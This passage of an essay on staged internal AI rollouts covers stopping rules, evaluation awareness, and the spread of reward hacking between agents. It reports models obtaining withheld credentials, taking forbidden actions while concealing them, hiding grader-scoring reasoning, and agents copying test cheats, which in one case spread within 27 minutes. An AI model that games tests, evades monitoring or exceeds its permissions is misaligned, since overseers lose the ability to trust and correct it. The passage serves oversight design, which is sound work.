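This rule would have stopped the rollout of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, early versions obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, for messaging services and for the system that stores the company's code. Anthropic considered the risk manageable and the model very valuable in early use, so a halt would have been a real loss. It would also have brought forward the training changes that later made the model safer.

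The same rule would be unworkable for minor violations. Suppose the company tolerates them at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it expects 3.2 in the first stage. Stopping at the first one would halt 96% of rollouts at that rate, and staff would learn to override the rule. A limit on the running total works better. When the expected number of events is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* events is approximately

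*e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!.

Adding these probabilities for eight or more events gives 2% when *m* is 3.2. If the true rate is three times the tolerated one, *m* is 9.6 and the probability is 74%. Stopping the rollout at the eighth minor violation would therefore rarely halt an acceptable model but usually halt a much worse one. Reviewers can check the total every hour without causing extra false alarms, because the total never goes down.

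Each halt also needs a condition for restarting, such as a repair that outside testers have failed to defeat. The company should test its shutdown controls before each stage. If reviewers haven't reached a decision within three days after a stage ends, access should stay as it is.

### Harm to people outside the group

Limiting the group to 20 staff does not limit the damage from any single event, because an agent can harm people who never use it. Suppose one completion in a million leads the model to break into another company's systems. Over eight days, the chance of a break-in is 3% with 20 staff and 96% with 2,000. Staging only delays the break-in unless the company learns something in the meantime.

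Narrowing a model's permissions does more to prevent this kind of harm than keeping the group of users small. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Limits can also fail, as they did when the long-task model posted to GitHub. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly took the post down, but it could not take the information back because other people had already used the method in their own entries.

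Smaller violations may also warn of larger ones. An agent that would break into another company's systems will probably search for credentials or probe its sandbox more often than it succeeds in a break-in. The stopping rule on credentials relies on this assumption, which is reasonable, but nobody has published figures on how often minor violations come before major ones.

### Models that behave differently under observation

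A model might behave well only while it suspects it is being tested, whereas a drug has the same effect whether or not anyone is watching. Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting tests. If a model behaved well only during the observation period, the wait would give reviewers false reassurance.

This objection applies less to staged use than to laboratory tests, because staff give the model real work. The company can also keep its monitoring the same at every stage and afterwards, since a capable model could detect the change if close monitoring were relaxed after eight days.

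Reviewers can also look inside the model. Anthropic found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while Mythos Preview took forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning gave no clear indication. In a few training episodes, the model considered how a grader would score its work without writing this down. Running the same checks during each stage would give reviewers evidence beyond the model's conduct.

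These measures would not catch a model that behaved well until it gained a particular power, such as control over its successor's training. This is a good reason to set a limit on permissions that stays in place however many days pass without an incident.

### Failures that spread between agents

The calculations above treat each completion as independent, but agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much this matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

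Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In many experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, often labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

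| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see six neighbours' previous work, with no labels. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

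A rollout that tested agents one at a time would therefore record a 7% rate of cheating and miss that the rate could exceed 90% in a team. Cheating can also spread quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through their shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving alerts would have been too long to prevent this.

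A small group of staff could still reveal such failures. In Vaid's experiments, cheating depended on the work agents could see, and the number of agents made little difference on its own. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. Twenty staff could run a network of 256 agents with about 13 each, so the company can look for contagion without giving the model to everyone.

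The number of agents that share a record should therefore count as part of the dose. In the schedule above, agents might work alone when they have narrow permissions, in small teams when they have medium permissions, and in large networks only when they have broad permissions. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests and warnings have reached the team. A company could also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, though nobody has yet tested whether that stops the spread.

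The evidence has limits. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Models also differ greatly, so a company cannot assume that results for another firm's model apply to its own. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

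Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. It says it is uncertain how strongly the exploits spread, since agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* also acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents interact at scale.

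### A small group's narrow range of work

As Anthropic's 24-hour test showed, a small group does a narrow range of work, and waiting longer does not widen it. Suppose a failure appears only in a kind of work that 1% of staff do. If the company picks 20 people at random, there is an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that the group includes anyone who does that work. With 200 people, the chance is 87%.

Deliberately choosing who gets access helps more than adding people. One person from each of 20 teams would cover far more kinds of work than 20 engineers from the same team. The schedule also gives many people access with narrow permissions before a small group tries broader ones, so people use the model for most of the company's work while it can do little damage. This would miss failures that occur only when unusual work is combined with broad permissions, so stages 3 and 4 should include the teams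 whose work differs most from ordinary programming, such as the staff who run finances or computing clusters.

### Exclusive access and power

A sentinel group deliberately concentrates access to a powerful model for a short time, which is the danger Stix and colleagues warned about. If senior managers chose the group's members from among their allies, or kept extending the first stage, they could use a safety measure for private advantage.

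A fixed schedule makes it harder to misuse early access to the model. The company can draw the first 20 people from ordinary staff, announce an end date for each stage, and give outside evaluators access to the model and its records from the first day. Extending a stage should require a written safety reason that the evaluators can see. The first group would also have the narrowest permissions, which limits what anyone could do with early access.

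The larger imbalance of power is between the company and everyone else. Two thousand employees are still a tiny group if nobody outside the company can use the model, and giving the rest of the staff access a few weeks sooner would hardly change that. Staging makes this imbalance worse only if it delays a public release, or if a company treats a trouble-free internal rollout as a reason to keep a model to itself.

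### The cost of delay

Seven weeks is a long time in this industry, and competition has already weakened a stronger commitment than this schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

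A staged rollout costs less than a full pause, because it has a planned end, training can continue throughout, and staff still have the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research *a* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it *b* times as fast. Withholding the new model for *T* days then delays a given result by

*T*(1 − *a*/*b*).

Anthropic explains that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported from Mythos Preview was relative to having no AI at all. It estimated that the gain in overall research progress was less than twofold, because experiments also need computing power. If *b* is 2 and the old model gave no help, a 49-day wait loses 24.5 days of progress. If the old model already made research 1.5 times as fast, the wait loses about 12 days. Both figures overstate the loss, since the schedule gives all staff a restricted version after 22 days.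 Later models may bring larger gains, which would increase the loss.

Staff may also overestimate what they are missing. In the first weeks of internal use, some claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different from what they had described.

A company could shorten the schedule by having its first users run more agents. If the 20 staff produced ten times as many completions, stage 1 would need only one day and stage 2 only two. With one-day reviews, all staff would have broad permissions after 28 days instead of 49. Week-long tasks would take up most of that time, and extra computing cannot expose their problems in a day. The faster schedule would also carry more risk, because at ten times the volume a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would occur about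 four times during a one-day review, compared with 1.2 times during the original three-day review.
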